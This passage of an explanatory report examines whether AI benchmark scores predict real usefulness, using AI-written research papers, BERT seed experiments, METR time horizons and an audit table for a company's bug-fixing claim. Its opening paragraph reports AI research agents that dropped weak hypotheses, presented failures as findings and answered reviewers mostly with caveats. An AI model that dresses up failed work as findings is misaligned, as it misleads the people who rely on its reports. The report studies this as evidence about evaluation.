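The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas. They tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped the hypotheses when the results were weak, and presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automatic reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later criticised, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

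Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach. Peer review is noisy even without these problems, and Kirgis and colleagues mention experiments in which two NeurIPS committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of papers. Still, these papers weren't borderline, and a second system, GPT-5.6 Sol in its developer's own harness, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. The results suggest that an agent's success at running experiments isn't good evidence that it can do open-ended research. They don't show how useful the agent would be to a researcher who chose the experiments.

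### When test results do carry over

Test results can also predict performance elsewhere. In an early experiment from *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) trained BERT 100 times to judge whether reviews of home and kitchen products were positive, changing only the random starting point. The 100 models were about equally accurate on such reviews but differed in accuracy on ten other kinds, such as film reviews.

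Yang and colleagues then scored each model on eight groups of reviews chosen by keywords, such as negations ("never") or comparisons ("better"). Adding these scores to overall accuracy significantly improved the prediction for five of the ten other kinds of review, while scores on random groups gave no similar improvement. The keyword group scores helped most with the kinds of review least like the original ones.

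ADeLe has since predicted newer models' results on whole benchmarks left out of its predictors' training data. But both projects use results on one test to predict results on another, while the company needs to predict how the model will perform in real use.

METR's maintainer study allows a rough check on that, because it includes five models. METR converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons:

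| Model | Horizon by automatic checks | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first on both measures, but GPT-5 drops from second to joint last. METR warns that the estimates are unstable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. Five models are also too few to measure how well one ranking predicts the other. The checks clearly overstate how long a task a model can handle, and give at best a rough idea of which model maintainers would prefer.

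Models have also become more useful as their scores have risen. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down, while more recent ones appear to speed them up considerably. METR no longer trusts this kind of trial, partly because some developers held back work that they expected AI to speed up, which would make the measured gain too small. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl software project, complained in 2025 of a flood of worthless AI-written security reports, but by April 2026 he was receiving more and more very good ones, nearly all written with AI's help. Neither example shows how much a rise in score adds to useful work.

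### An audit of the bug-fixing case

In the company's claim record, a patch is successful if it passes the checks. Suppose the company wants to use the model on a private repository that it left out of the test, with programmers reviewing every patch.

Anyone applying a test result to real work can't assume that careful review will happen. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, in which about a quarter of maintainers had no check for AI-assisted code. More merged code also doesn't necessarily mean more finished work. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a study of more than 700 companies by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard. After companies introduced coding agents, the number of merge requests rose by 23% and the average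 time to merge one rose by 49%, but the rate at which companies completed tasks didn't change significantly. The study compares companies before and after they adopted agents, and doesn't look at test scores.

Here is the audit, assuming that the company has already excluded recited fixes and faulty checks from its 170 passes:

| Step in the argument | Verdict | Reason | Who could supply the missing evidence |
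|---|---|---|---|
| From the 200 reports to other old reports, with each project counting equally: at least 80% pass | Supported | 170 of 200 passed | Nothing is missing |
| From there to all old reports, with each report counting once: 85% pass | Defeated | Weighted by frequency, the estimate is 74%, with a 95% upper bound of about 83% | The company, by testing more reports from busy projects to see whether the rate reaches 80% |
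| From old reports to those that arrive in 2027 | Unresolved | The test contains no reports from 2027 | The company, by running the model on new reports each month |
| From the twenty projects to the private repository | Unresolved | None of the 200 reports came from it | The repository's maintainers, who can supply reports and write checks |
| From passing the checks to passing review | Unresolved | METR found a large gap, but for other models and projects | Reviewers, by judging the model's patches mixed with human ones |
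| From passing review to merged code that works | Unresolved | Reviewers miss some faults, and Raida and Hou didn't follow patches after merging | The company, from records of patches it later reversed or repaired |
| From merged patches to fewer open bugs | Unresolved | More merge requests need not mean that more work gets finished | Managers, by comparing teams that use the model with teams that don't |

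The company doesn't have to settle every row, because it can replace most of the chain by running the model on new reports from the private repository, having programmers review the patches as usual, and following the merged ones for six months. If 100 merged patches from independent reports all go six months without being reversed or repaired, the company can say with 95% confidence that at most 3.0% of such patches will need either in that time. If 74% of patches pass the checks and reviewers accept two thirds of those, the company will need a little over 200 reports to get 100 merged patches. The results wouldn't cover a different version of the model, so its developer would have to keep the tested version available or announce any change.
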